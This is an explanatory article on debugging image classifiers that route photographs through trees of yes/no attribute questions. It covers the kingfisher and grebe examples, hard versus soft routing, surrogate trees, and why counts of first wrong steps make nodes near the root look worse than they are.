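# Locating an Image Classifier's Mistakes on the Path Through an Attribute Tree, and the Limits of the Method

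## Attributes, decision trees and the path behind one mistake

Some image classifiers identify what a photograph shows by answering a series of yes/no questions about visible properties, such as whether a bird has white underparts or a black beak. When the classification is wrong, an analyst can go back through the answers and look for the one that sent the photograph down the wrong path. This is a kind of debugging within interpretable machine learning, the field that tries to help people understand how learned models work.

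*Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two photographs of a Green Kingfisher. The model applies the same questions in the same order to both. The first four concern white underparts, a solid breast pattern, a black beak and an "all-purpose" beak (a bill of no specialised shape), and the answers are identical for the two photographs. The fifth question is whether the bird has black wings. For one photograph the model's answer is yes, and it labels the bird correctly. For the other, which shows the bird in flight, the model's answer is no, and it labels the bird a Belted Kingfisher, a closely related species without black wings. The model also keeps a running estimate of each species' probability, which changes sharply at the fifth question.

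The mistake can therefore be traced to step five. But the black wings are not visible in the photograph of the flying bird. Someone who had only that picture might well answer "no" too, while someone who knew the species would answer "yes". It is harder than it first appears to tell whether the model made an error at this step or gave a fair answer that the answer key marks as wrong, and some terms need to be defined first.

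### From pixels to a path

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, layered functions with millions of adjustable numbers that training tunes on labelled examples. The network usually computes a probability for every label, and the classifier returns the most probable one. These probabilities don't show how the network arrived at them. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) argues that practitioners have little insight into the steps that led to a wrong label, which makes systematic faults hard to spot.

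An attribute is a property of the pictured object that a person can name and judge to be present or absent, such as "has stripes". Alaniz and colleagues add that several classes share each attribute. Sharing makes attributes useful as questions, since "has stripes" separates tigers and zebras from many other animals at once. It also means that a person can check the answer without being able to tell the final classes apart.

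A decision tree arranges such questions in a branching order. Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, an earlier version of the same work, use a toy case that comes down to two questions:

```
furry?
 ├─ no  → vehicle
 └─ yes → whiskers?
           ├─ yes → cat
           └─ no  → dog
```

Each point in the diagram is a node. The inner nodes hold questions, and the top one is the root. The end nodes are leaves, and each holds a class label. A picture's path is the single route it takes from the root to a leaf, including the answers along the way. For example, the path "furry: yes, whiskers: no, dog" is also a rule for classifying anything furry without whiskers as a dog.

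(Dogs do have whiskers. The toy tree works only if "whiskers" means something like "conspicuous whiskers", and real attribute lists are full of words that need this sort of charity.)

Suppose the tree labels a cat wrongly. If the cat has its back to the camera, the answer to "furry?" is yes, the answer to "whiskers?" is no, and the label is dog. If the cat is a hairless breed, the answer to "furry?" at the root is no, and the label is vehicle without the tree ever reaching the whiskers question. The two mistakes would need very different repairs. In a tree of two questions, the labels "dog" and "vehicle" give some indication of this difference, but in a larger tree the labels alone would not.

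Trees for real tasks are larger because each yes/no answer carries little information. A sequence of *k* answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> classes, so a tree for 50 animals must have at least one path with six or more questions, and a tree for 200 bird species must have at least one with eight or more. A person can still read through a path of that length in under a minute.

The tree needs something to supply its answers, because a question like "black wings?" is itself a hard problem in image recognition. The kingfisher model has two jointly trained parts. One receives the photograph and predicts the attributes, while the other never receives the photograph and picks the next question using only the answers so far. The path therefore records everything that passed between the two parts, but not how the first part computed each answer from the pixels.

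### Two related designs

Much of the evidence on debugging with attributes comes from models that have no tree. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) put one such model, the concept bottleneck model, into its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. It first predicts a list of concepts from the image, then predicts the label from that list alone. A concept is any human-understandable unit that a model is made to predict or that is used to explain the model. Attributes are yes/no concepts, but a concept can also have several levels, such as a radiologist's grade for the narrowing of a knee joint. Because the label depends only on the list, a user who sees a wrong entry can correct it and recompute the label, a step known as intervention. The main difference from a tree is that a bottleneck model predicts all its concepts at once (112 in Koh and colleagues' bird model), so an analyst can find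 wrong concepts but no *first* wrong one.

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, and it can often label pictures without training on the task's own examples. In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) make such models follow a decision tree one node at a time. Each call sends the full image with one node's question, and the answer determines which question comes next, so a path through *k* inner nodes takes *k* separate calls. The procedure never goes back, so one wrong answer near the root excludes the correct class.

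### The birds and the animals

This research repeatedly uses two collections of photographs. The first is usually called CUB. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the photo site Flickr, about 60 for most species. They took their list of 312 yes/no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Nearly all the attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the body. They fall into 28 groups, and the belly colour group contains 15 attributes.

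That makes CUB a natural dataset for attribute trees, but also a difficult one. Some of its species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. The birds also fly, swim and perch partly behind branches, so the part a question is about may be hidden, as with the kingfisher's wings.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, supplied the attribute labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a single worker marked each attribute of an image as present or absent and added a certainty score ranging from "not observable" to "definitely". Many researchers discard this image-level detail. Koh and colleagues considered the individual labels too noisy and took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black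 wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. Alaniz and colleagues also train on class-level attributes, with the same 50% threshold. The flying kingfisher is therefore scored against the attributes of its species, and disputes over what counts as correct begin with this choice.

The second collection is AWA2 (Animals with Attributes 2), which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced. It has 85 attributes and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, from 100 of moles to 1,645 of horses. The attributes are assigned to each class rather than to each photograph, so every tiger picture has the same list. A camera can't record some of them. When Alaniz and Akata trained their model on AWA2, the question at the root of the tree was whether the animal eats meat. A photograph rarely shows that, so the model has to infer it from something else about the animal.

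AWA2 also has a case similar to the kingfisher one. Two tiger photographs follow the same path for five decisions. The sixth decision is whether the animal has stripes. The model predicts no stripes for one of them, a white tiger, and labels it a lion.

The researchers chose both examples by hand, so the examples alone cannot establish how often a wrong label comes with a wrong attribute. Alaniz and Akata also measured how often the answers along the path matched the human labels. On AWA2, they matched 97.2% of the time when the final label was right and 84.0% when it was wrong. On CUB, the figures were 75.3% and 71.5%. The gap on AWA2 is large enough to make reading the path worthwhile. The gap on CUB is small and, more strikingly, about a quarter of the answers disagreed with the human labels even on photographs that the model named correctly. That early model was also weak on birds, with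 under 45% of species right.

The 2021 version performs much better, with 98.1% accuracy on AWA2 and 77.9% on CUB, against 98.2% and 79.0% for an ordinary network with no tree. Both CUB figures may be too high, because Caltech warns that CUB photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which both networks were first trained. The 2021 version still misnames more than one in five of the birds, so most of the mistakes worth examining are on CUB.

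### A path and a heat map

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which lays colour over the pixels that most influenced the output. Heat maps work with almost any network and need no attribute labels, which is an advantage because, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out, labelling concepts for every image is costly.

A heat map doesn't show why a network chose one class over another. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) shows two CUB pictures of grebes, which are diving water birds. The two heat maps look extremely similar, and both highlight the bird. The network labelled one picture Eared Grebe and the other Horned Grebe, and one of those labels is wrong. An engineer trying to fix the error would learn from the maps that the network had used the bird rather than the water, but not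 why it had chosen the wrong species.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) compares two maps of evidence for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps are essentially the same, which she attributes to the fact that such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. She also objects to publishing maps for the correct label only, because readers then can't see that the map for an absurd label would have looked just as convincing.

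Saliency maps are also limited because some attributes of an object have no single location in the picture. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, found that the maps led people to notice the highlighted features. It also warns that the maps usually don't highlight general attributes, which can't be tied to individual pixels, and that people may then give those attributes too little weight. A node in a tree avoids this problem because its question can be about size or overall shape as easily as about a beak.

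A path is more useful than a heat map for the grebes because it would show the last question with the same answer for both pictures and the first with different answers. As Wan and colleagues note, a person can verify or challenge each intermediate decision separately. Someone can check the claim "Black wings: no" against the photograph, which they can't do with a warm patch over the bird's back.

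Still, the heat map is more useful in one important case, when the classifier relies on the background. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier deliberately trained to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. From the predictions alone, more than a third of the students trusted the classifier, and a little less than half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Highlighting the image regions behind a prediction made the snow obvious. A path of animal attributes would contain no question about snow. It might read "grey coat: yes, pointed ears: yes" and look sensible even if the background had influenced every answer.

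Reading a wrong path means answering three questions. The first is where the path went wrong, given that even the answer key is open to dispute. The second is why it went wrong there. The model may have misread a visible wing, the wing may have been out of view, or the question may have been a poor one for that species. The third is what could be wrong with the model that the path cannot show, because every answer on it looks right.

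## How the tree is connected to the image classifier

An analyst has to know whether a path produced the label before searching that path for the wrong step. In some designs, the classifier can reach a label only through the tree. In others, an ordinary network chooses the label, and a separate procedure then builds a tree to explain it. The printed paths can look the same, but in the second kind of design, a wrong step may be a fault in the explanation rather than in the classifier.

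The best-known designs date from 2019 to 2024. Their accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest, but newer systems connect trees to networks in much the same ways, so the older designs are still a good guide to what a path records.

### A tree that receives only yes or no

The kingfisher model has the tightest connection. Alaniz and colleagues run its two networks in a loop:

1. The questioning network selects one attribute.
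2. The answering network, the only one that receives the photograph, returns a single bit: 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent.
3. The questioning network stores the attribute and the bit in a table, and computes a probability for every class from that table alone.
4. The sequence of answers so far determines the next attribute. The loop ends when one class passes 95% or the number of steps reaches a limit.

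The photograph can affect the class probabilities only through the bits in the table, so two photographs with the same answers get the same label, however different they look. If that label is wrong, either some answer was wrong or the answers were all right but didn't single out the correct species. The answering network computes its attributes once per photograph, so its answer about black wings is the same wherever the question appears in the tree.

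Alaniz and colleagues train the two networks together, by minimising a combined loss over the *T* steps of the loop:

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [ (1 − λ) · *L*<sub>class</sub>(*t*) + λ · *L*<sub>attribute</sub>(*t*) ]

The class term is large when the correct class has a low probability after step *t*, so averaging it over the steps rewards the model for giving the correct class a high probability early. The attribute term is large when the answer at step *t* disagrees with the attribute list for the class. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. With λ at 0, the model learns its own yes/no splits, which have no names. The version with named splits uses λ = 0.2.

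At that setting, the class term has four times the weight of the attribute term. Training therefore rewards the "black wings" bit mainly for helping to separate species and only partly for matching its name. As a result, the bit can carry more information about the species than its name implies, which is called leakage.

The attribute term covers only the attributes that the questioning network selects, so the model can drop those that are hard to predict or of little use. It typically keeps 38 of the 312 attributes on CUB and 34 of the 85 on AWA2. A short list is easier to check, but if two sparrows differ only in an attribute the model has dropped, no path can separate them.

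Mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | AWA2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no tree | 98.2 | 79.0 |
| Recurrent tree, unnamed splits (λ = 0) | 98.0 | 78.1 |
| Recurrent tree, named attributes (λ = 0.2) | 98.1 | 77.9 |
| Ordinary tree fitted to predicted attributes | 97.9 | 70.6 |
| Ordinary tree fitted to the network's raw features | 92.3 | 43.5 |

Naming the splits lowered accuracy on CUB by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The ordinary trees did much worse on CUB's bird images, so some ways of building a readable path do lower accuracy. Naming the splits also requires attribute labels. ImageNet has none, so Alaniz and colleagues could train only the unnamed version there, which reached 72.8%, against 73.0% for the plain network.

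After training, they write the questioning network out as an explicit tree, so that only the answering network remains opaque. They call this step distillation. They run the training photographs through the model and add a node whenever a new sequence of answers occurs. In use, the questioning network always selects its most probable question, so the tree gives the same labels as the network does from the same answers. However, a photograph whose sequence of answers never occurred in training would have no node in the tree.

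### Hard and soft routing

The kingfisher model uses hard routing, so each answer sends the photograph down one branch, and the nodes on the other branches have no effect on the label. Under soft routing, each node assigns a probability to each of its branches, and the label depends on all the leaves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) calls the choice of routing rule the core challenge in designing interpretable neural trees. The choice also affects debugging because, under soft routing, there may be no single step that caused a mistake.

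*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) builds its "neural-backed decision tree" from the last layer of an ordinary classifier. That layer holds a list of weights for each class, and the network scores a class by multiplying each of the photograph's features by its corresponding weight and adding the results. *NBDT* repeatedly pairs the classes, and then the groups of classes, whose weights are most alike, until a single root connects them all. Each inner node gets the average of the weights of all the classes below it.

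Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the scores. A node therefore compares the mean score of the classes on one side with the mean score of those on the other, and converts the two means into probabilities. If the means are *a* and *b*, the first branch gets 1/(1 + e<sup>*b*−*a*</sup>). The probability of a class *k* is the product of the branch probabilities along its path:

*p*(*k*) = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *p*(next node towards *k* | node *i*)

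Hard routing takes the likelier branch at each node. Soft routing computes *p*(*k*) for every leaf and picks the largest. The two can disagree, as they do for these invented scores in a tree of four classes:

| Class | Score | Branch at the root | Probability at the next node | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.5 | animal, 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Dog | 2.9 | animal, 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Ship | 6.0 | vehicle, 0.45 | 0.998 | 0.45 |
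| Aeroplane | 0.0 | vehicle, 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

The animals have a mean score of 3.2 and the vehicles 3.0, so the root gives "animal" a slightly higher probability than "vehicle". Hard routing follows the "animal" branch and ends at "cat". Soft routing picks "ship", because the ship-or-aeroplane node gives "ship" a probability close to 1, which more than makes up for the slightly lower probability of "vehicle" at the root.

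If the photograph shows a ship, soft routing has corrected a mistake at the root, which is why Wan and colleagues prefer it. It can do this only when the root's prediction is uncertain. In a tree of this shape, if the root assigns a probability below one third to the branch containing the true class, later nodes cannot correct the mistake.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The root correctly favours "animal" and the next node correctly favours "cat", but the label is still "ship". The node under "vehicle", which a cat should never have reached, was confident enough in "ship" to decide the result. An analyst who read only the winning path (vehicle, then ship) would blame the root, even though it favoured the correct branch. Under soft routing, the printed path identifies the winning leaf, but the reasons it won may lie elsewhere in the tree.

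How often this matters depends on the task. With a large network, Wan and colleagues measured 97.55% accuracy for both kinds of routing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, hard routing scored 82.2% and soft routing 83.0%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 64.4% and 67.7%, so the two must have given different labels to at least 3.3% of the photographs.

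The tree also doesn't describe the network it came from. When Wan and colleagues rearranged a smaller network into a tree without further training, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 75.9% to 61.9% with soft routing and 57.6% with hard routing. Training with an added loss term that penalises wrong path probabilities raised the soft version's accuracy to 77.1%. A path through the finished tree comes from this retrained model, so an engineer who has deployed the original network can't use it to explain that network's mistakes.

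Each node splits a group of classes without being assigned an attribute to split on. Wan and colleagues name the nodes afterwards using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning. A node above "cat" and "dog" gets the narrowest category that covers both, "mammal". WordNet has no suitable entry for a group that shares only a shape or a setting, such as pencils and wires, or fish and boats.

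They tested the names by sending photographs of unfamiliar classes through a node and counting how many took the branch that matched the node's name. The share was 74.8% for "animal vs. vehicle" but only 54.9% for "placental vs. vertebrate", not much better than chance. Placental mammals are vertebrates, so it is hard to say which branch would be correct. They also found that 88% of seashore photographs ended up among vehicles with a blue background. When a photograph seems to take the wrong branch at one of these nodes, the cause may be an inaccurate name.

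### Nodes that test for an image patch

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert present ProtoTree, a model that uses no named attributes and needs only species labels for training. Each node learns a prototype, a short list of numbers describing a small patch of an image, such as a red throat. To route a photograph, the node compares its prototype with every position in the network's feature map and keeps the smallest distance, *d*. The probability of the "present" branch is e<sup>−*d*</sup>, so "present" is the more likely branch when *d* is below about 0.69.

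After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph, so each node can display that patch. The replacement hardly changes the accuracy. The CUB tree has about 200 prototypes, and an average path passes through eight of them.

ProtoTree reached 82.2% on CUB, compared with 77.9% for the kingfisher model. But ProtoTree's underlying network was first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while the kingfisher model's was first trained on ImageNet. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of tree is better.

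Nauta and colleagues claim that an analyst can easily identify the node responsible for a misclassification by following the series of decisions. Part of this claim is well supported. ProtoTree trains with soft routing, and its prediction is a weighted sum over all the leaves, so a single path might have been a poor summary. When they switched the trained tree to hard routing, which takes the likelier branch at each node, it gave the same label as the soft tree for 98.7% of test images, with an accuracy of 82.1%.

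Most images are easy, though, so agreement over all images can overstate agreement on the mistakes, which matter most for debugging. The hard version mislabels about 18% of the birds. If all the disagreements fell among those, the soft tree would give a different label for about 7% of the mistakes, and the path would still be a fair account of at least nine in ten.

These figures bear on a broader objection to soft trees by Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, they call soft trees black boxes because every input travels down every path and touches every parameter. They add that converting a soft tree to a hard one considerably reduces its accuracy. ProtoTree is a counterexample to the second point and weakens the first, but the objection has more force for the neural-backed tree on TinyImageNet. Anyone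 with access to the model can check whether the objection applies to a particular mistake by running both soft and hard routing on that photograph.

*Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) trains with hard routing from the start, sending each image down exactly one path. It argues that soft routing fails when a model is supposed to gather evidence one step at a time. The model's inner nodes also contribute evidence about the class, whereas those of a classical soft tree only route the image. The kingfisher model had combined a single path with a running class estimate five years earlier.

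The weaker part of the ProtoTree claim is the meaning of "responsible". An analyst can find the node where a misclassified bird left the usual route of its species. It is harder to tell whether the node's answer was wrong, because nobody has labelled which photographs contain something that resembles a given patch. Some of the patches show background, and one path to a White-breasted Nuthatch includes a piece of sky. The answer "present" may be accurate there, and the test itself may be bad.

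### Trees fitted after training

In the designs so far, the tree helps choose the label. Yang and Wang (2024), in *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, instead build a tree for an already trained classifier without changing its decisions. A large language model lists visual attributes for each class and arranges them in a tree, from general to specific. For each attribute, a search engine or image generator supplies 5 to 30 images, which the classifier's own feature extractor converts into points in its feature space. Yang and Wang then remove attributes with few training images nearby and request finer detail for those with many.

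The classifier first labels a new photograph. The procedure then opens the attribute tree for that label, finds the nodes whose pictures are closest to the photograph in feature space, and prints the paths to them. The label is the root of this tree, rather than a leaf as in an ordinary decision tree, so no step on a printed path could have sent the photograph to a different class.

Yang and Wang give the example of a white shark that the classifier labelled a killer whale. The explanation included "fins", which both animals have, and "wide tail flukes", which sharks lack. They take the second attribute as a sign of a potential error in the model. They may be right, since the photograph's features did lie near those of fluke pictures. But the procedure searched only the killer whale tree, so it would have returned the nearest killer whale attributes for any photograph with that label. The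 flukes may therefore be a result of the wrong label rather than its cause.

Yang and Wang measure how faithful their trees are to the classifier, using the average distance between a photograph's features and the nodes of its tree. Their trees score better than the alternatives they tried. However, the pruning and growing explicitly reduce this distance, and a small distance doesn't show that an attribute influenced the label.

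Surrogate trees come closer to testing influence. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. The usual procedure for images comes from LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced. It cuts the photograph into segments, makes many copies with random segments hidden, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model to predict the output from the list of visible segments. LIME itself fits a weighted sum, while Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, fit a small tree with nodes such as "is segment 28 visible?".

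Surrogates are judged by fidelity, which is how closely their outputs match the network's, usually with more weight on copies that resemble the original. Even high fidelity can be too low for debugging. Shi and colleagues explain a photograph of a room for which the network gave "table lamp" 0.479 and "studio couch" 0.420. Their trees gave the lamp 0.431 and the couch 0.468. Shi and colleagues count this as good fidelity because both errors are under 0.05 and much smaller than those of the weighted sums. But the trees rank the couch above the lamp, which reverses the network's order.

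Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, deal with part of this problem by fitting one tree for several classes at once. They also show how to make fidelity perfect. For each leaf, they take the copy with the fewest hidden segments that reaches it, run the network on that copy, and replace the leaf's prediction with the network's output. The tree is then exact for those copies. To be exact for every combination of *d* segments, it must be a complete tree with 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. That is feasible for their photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, which has eight segments and needs 256 leaves. Shi and colleagues use a chameleon photograph with at least 61 segments, which is too many for a complete tree.

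The surrogate tree's path is not a record of the network's reasoning, even if the tree reproduces the network's outputs perfectly. A complete tree is equivalent to a table of inputs and outputs, so it stays exact whatever order its questions come in. The fitting algorithm chooses that order, so the first step on the path has no counterpart in the network. The original photograph also has all its segments visible, so it follows the "visible" branch at every node, and none of those branches can be wrong.

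The useful information is on the branches outside the photograph's path. In the tennis ball example, the network labelled the photograph "tennis ball" with over 99% probability. Hiding the segment with the ball changed the label to "golden retriever", with 98% probability. This result describes the network itself, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on the altered picture. If "tennis ball" had been wrong, the experiment would have identified the region responsible, but not how the network interpreted it.

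Such facts depend on how the analyst hides parts of the image. Sokol and Flach kept a single segment of a husky photograph and covered the rest. The network's top label was "Eskimo dog" (77%) when they covered each segment with its own average colour, and "Siberian husky" (59%) when they used solid black. They warn that a surrogate can mislead people who don't know how closely it matches the classifier. A newer variant, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), fits all the surrogate's splits together instead of one at a time, which may give a closer imitation of the classifier, though still an imitation.

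A surrogate tree can also replace part of the classifier. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, extending a method from 2024, cut a trained network after its last convolutional layer and replaced the later layers with a hard tree fitted to mimic them. The path through the tree produces the label in this hybrid, but the same tree is still a surrogate for the original network. They tested this on LeNet-5, a small early network, with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The tree had 12 leaves and an error rate of 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the full network's.

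A diagnosis based on the surrogate tree correctly predicted how the network would respond to a change in one hand-picked image, which gives some reason to trust such diagnoses. Both the network and the tree had mistaken an oddly shaped bag for a shoe. The node that separates bags from sneakers relied heavily on the top left of the picture, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has a gap. When Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew in the missing corner, both the tree and the network changed their label to "bag".

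### Inside a node

Even when the path produces the label, we can inspect only which answers led from one node to the next. The network that answers the question at each node is as opaque as any other image classifier, and so are the vision-language models that Mesabah and colleagues prompt.

Some designs partly show what each node responds to. ProtoTree displays the image patch that each node checks for, but Nauta and colleagues found it was not always clear why the model rated an image as similar to a patch, since the match might rest on colour or shape. They also found that patches near the root, where a wrong turn affects the most classes, were sometimes less clear than those near the leaves. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán can map which image regions feed into a node, but they concede that the precise meaning of the features from those regions is hard to understand.

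Making these trees more accurate can hide more of the computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* describes trees with attention or transformer layers along the branches, which transform the network's representation of the image between nodes. The list of decisions is as short as before, but it doesn't show these transformations.

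## How to find the first wrong step

To find where a path went wrong, an analyst needs the stored questions and answers, the true class of the photograph, and a reference answer for each question, meaning the answer that counts as correct. The search itself takes a few lines:

```
for each step on the path, starting at the root:
    if the answer is unreadable:               stop, report "unresolved" here
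    if the answer differs from the reference:  stop, report this step
if the path ends without a difference:         report "no wrong step"
```

The "unresolved" outcome covers cases where a vision-language model may refuse a question or hedge. Mesabah and colleagues replay every stored path against the tree in this way and end each replay at the first wrong or unresolved answer.

The replay stops at the first wrong step because the later questions were meant for other classes. Once the hairless cat has gone down the "vehicle" branch, the next question might be "wheels?". The answer "no" is true, but it can't return the cat to the correct branch. Counting it as a success would overstate that node's accuracy, and counting it as an error would attribute to that node a mistake made at the root.

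A mislabelled photograph with no wrong step is informative too. Either the questions can't separate two of the classes, or the photograph's own label is wrong. (All of this assumes hard routing, since under soft routing several nodes may share the responsibility.)

The difficult part is choosing the reference answers, which can come from a list of attributes for the whole class or from someone's description of the single photograph. Alaniz and colleagues instead use the most probable path for the class. They compare the flying kingfisher's path with the most probable path for Green Kingfishers and look for the point where the two separate. This works even if the tree's splits are unnamed, but a species whose males and females look different may have two common paths, and the most probable one will be that of the sex with more photographs.

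### Three tests for a wrong step

Researchers use at least three tests, which don't always pick the same step:

- The label test: the answer contradicts the attribute label.
- The branch test: the branch taken no longer leads to any leaf with the true class.
- The probability test: the model's leading class changes sharply.

Mesabah and colleagues use the branch test. Their trees have exactly one leaf per class, so only one branch at each node leads to the true class. If the tree also places every class according to its attribute labels, the label test and the branch test always agree.

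If each class has only one leaf, the analyst can find the first wrong step without the stored path. The paths from the root to the true leaf and the predicted leaf separate at their lowest common ancestor, which is where the classifier took its first wrong step. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) uses the height of this node above the leaves to measure how severe a mistake is, an idea from the papers that introduced ImageNet. By this measure, confusing a tern with a truck is a more severe mistake than confusing two species of tern.

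*H²EDL* (2026), which classifies images into a hierarchy of labels, reports the depth of the first incorrect branch for wrong predictions only, so that the figure doesn't just reflect accuracy. It also counts how many mistakes stay on the correct branch down to a given level. On aircraft photographs, 46.2% of its mistakes still had the correct manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary classifier with indistinguishable accuracy on the final labels. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore first go wrong at different depths.

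The label test and the branch test can disagree when a class occupies several leaves. Biologists know this situation from printed identification keys, which are decision trees that a person follows. Dallwitz, Paine and Zurcher (2000) point out in *Principles of interactive keys* that a user's error at one node inevitably leads to a wrong name unless the key's author has provided for it. The author can do so by placing the same animal at several endpoints. *A survey of keys for the identification of newly described insect genera* found eleven keys in which at least one genus appeared at more than one endpoint. In one of them, 37 of the 130 genera appeared between two and five times.

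An invented tree for two bird species shows what happens to the tests. Among Baltimore Orioles, only males have a black crown, but both sexes have white wing bars, which Prothonotary Warblers lack.

```
black crown?
 ├─ yes → Baltimore Oriole
 └─ no  → white wing bars?
           ├─ yes → Baltimore Oriole
           └─ no  → Prothonotary Warbler
```

Suppose the training photographs show 35 male orioles, 25 female orioles and 40 warblers. Most of the oriole photographs show a black crown, so the species label for "black crown" is yes. Given a photograph of a female oriole, the model correctly answers "no" to the crown question, then fails to detect the wing bars and labels the bird a warbler.

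The label test identifies the crown question as the first wrong step, because "no" contradicts the species label. The branch test identifies the wing-bar question, because the classifier could still reach an oriole until then. The probability test could identify either. The probability of an oriole falls from 60% to 38% after the crown answer (25 of the remaining 65 photographs), which changes the leading class, but the larger fall, from 38% to zero, comes after the wing-bar answer. Only the wing-bar answer was a mistake about the picture, so an engineer who relied on the label test would try to repair a question the classifier had answered correctly.

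The two tests can also disagree in the opposite case, when an answer matches the label but sends the photograph away from its species. The kingfisher model places each species wherever the network's answers sent its training photographs, even if those answers were wrong. If the network nearly always misses a species' black beak, the leaf for that species will be under "black beak: no". A photograph in which the network does recognise the beak will then leave the path to that leaf and be assigned to the wrong species. The beak answer passes the label test, but the branch test correctly identifies it as the step that caused the mistake.

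The probability test needs no reference answer, so a user can apply it to a photograph whose true class is unknown. Alaniz and Akata suggest using sharp changes in the predicted class to spot the critical decisions. But a sharp change often follows a correct answer, since a good question is supposed to distinguish between classes. A wrong answer early in the path can also cause very little change, for example when it lowers the true class's probability from 2% to zero. The test is a reasonable way to choose which answer to check against the picture first, but it doesn't reliably show whether that answer was wrong.

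For a tree with hard routing, the branch test seems the best way to find the first wrong step, because it identifies the step after which the classifier could no longer reach the correct label. Checking whether the answer at that step was wrong about the photograph also requires a label for that attribute in the photograph.

### Why counts mislead

One wrong path may be an accident, so an engineer usually wants to know which nodes go wrong most often. The engineer can run the search on every mislabelled photograph and count the first wrong steps at each node, but these counts make nodes near the root look worse than they are.

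Define the accuracy *a<sub>k</sub>* of step *k* as the share of correct answers among the photographs that reached it without an earlier error. For the first error to fall at step *k*, all the earlier answers have to be right and this one wrong:

*P*(first error at step *k*) = (1 − *a<sub>k</sub>*) · *a*<sub>1</sub> · *a*<sub>2</sub> · … · *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>

The formula doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent, because each *a<sub>k</sub>* already refers only to the photographs that got that far. Here is the result for 10,000 photographs on a path of six questions, each with 95% accuracy:

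| Step | Photographs arriving | First errors | Share of all first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 9,500 | 475 | 17.9% |
| 3 | 9,025 | 451 | 17.0% |
| 4 | 8,574 | 429 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 8,145 | 407 | 15.4% |
| 6 | 7,738 | 387 | 14.6% |

About 73.5% of the photographs reach the right leaf. About 19% of the first errors occur at step one and about 15% at step six, although all six questions are equally good.

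Branching makes the distortion far larger. In a balanced tree with 64 classes, the 387 errors at the sixth level are spread over 32 nodes, or about 12 each, while the root has 500. Judged by count, the root looks about forty times worse than a sixth-level node, though the two are equally accurate. Real trees show the same pattern. In Mesabah and colleagues' tree for traffic signs, the root had about 350 first errors and the fifth level about 40, even though the root's error rate was lower.

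Nodes should therefore be compared by error rate, with the number of photographs given beside it, because few photographs reach the deep nodes. The usual CUB test set has 5,794 photographs, or about 29 per species, so a node that separates the last two species on a branch gets at most about 58. If its true accuracy were 95%, it would make about three mistakes on average, and anything from none to six would be unremarkable. Some of the nodes on a list of the "worst nodes" in a bird tree will be there by chance.

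A deep node's accuracy rate can mislead because the node receives only photographs that passed every earlier question, and those are probably the clearer ones. Mesabah and colleagues therefore treat node accuracy as a description of how the tree performs in operation, not as a measure of how hard each question is.

The same selection can distort a comparison between two versions of a system. When Mesabah and colleagues tried a second format for the answers, whichever version failed earlier on a photograph answered fewer and shallower questions. On handwritten digits, the new format appeared to raise node accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. The difference was 8.3 points among the nodes that both versions had reached. With 20 images, neither difference was distinguishable from chance, but the gap between them suggests how much the choice of nodes can matter.

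### The order of the questions

Which wrong step comes first also depends on the order of the questions, and that order may be arbitrary. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) draw two trees for the rule "X₁ and X₂", one starting with X₁ and the other with X₂. The two trees always give the same label, and McTavish and colleagues consider both orders equally justified.

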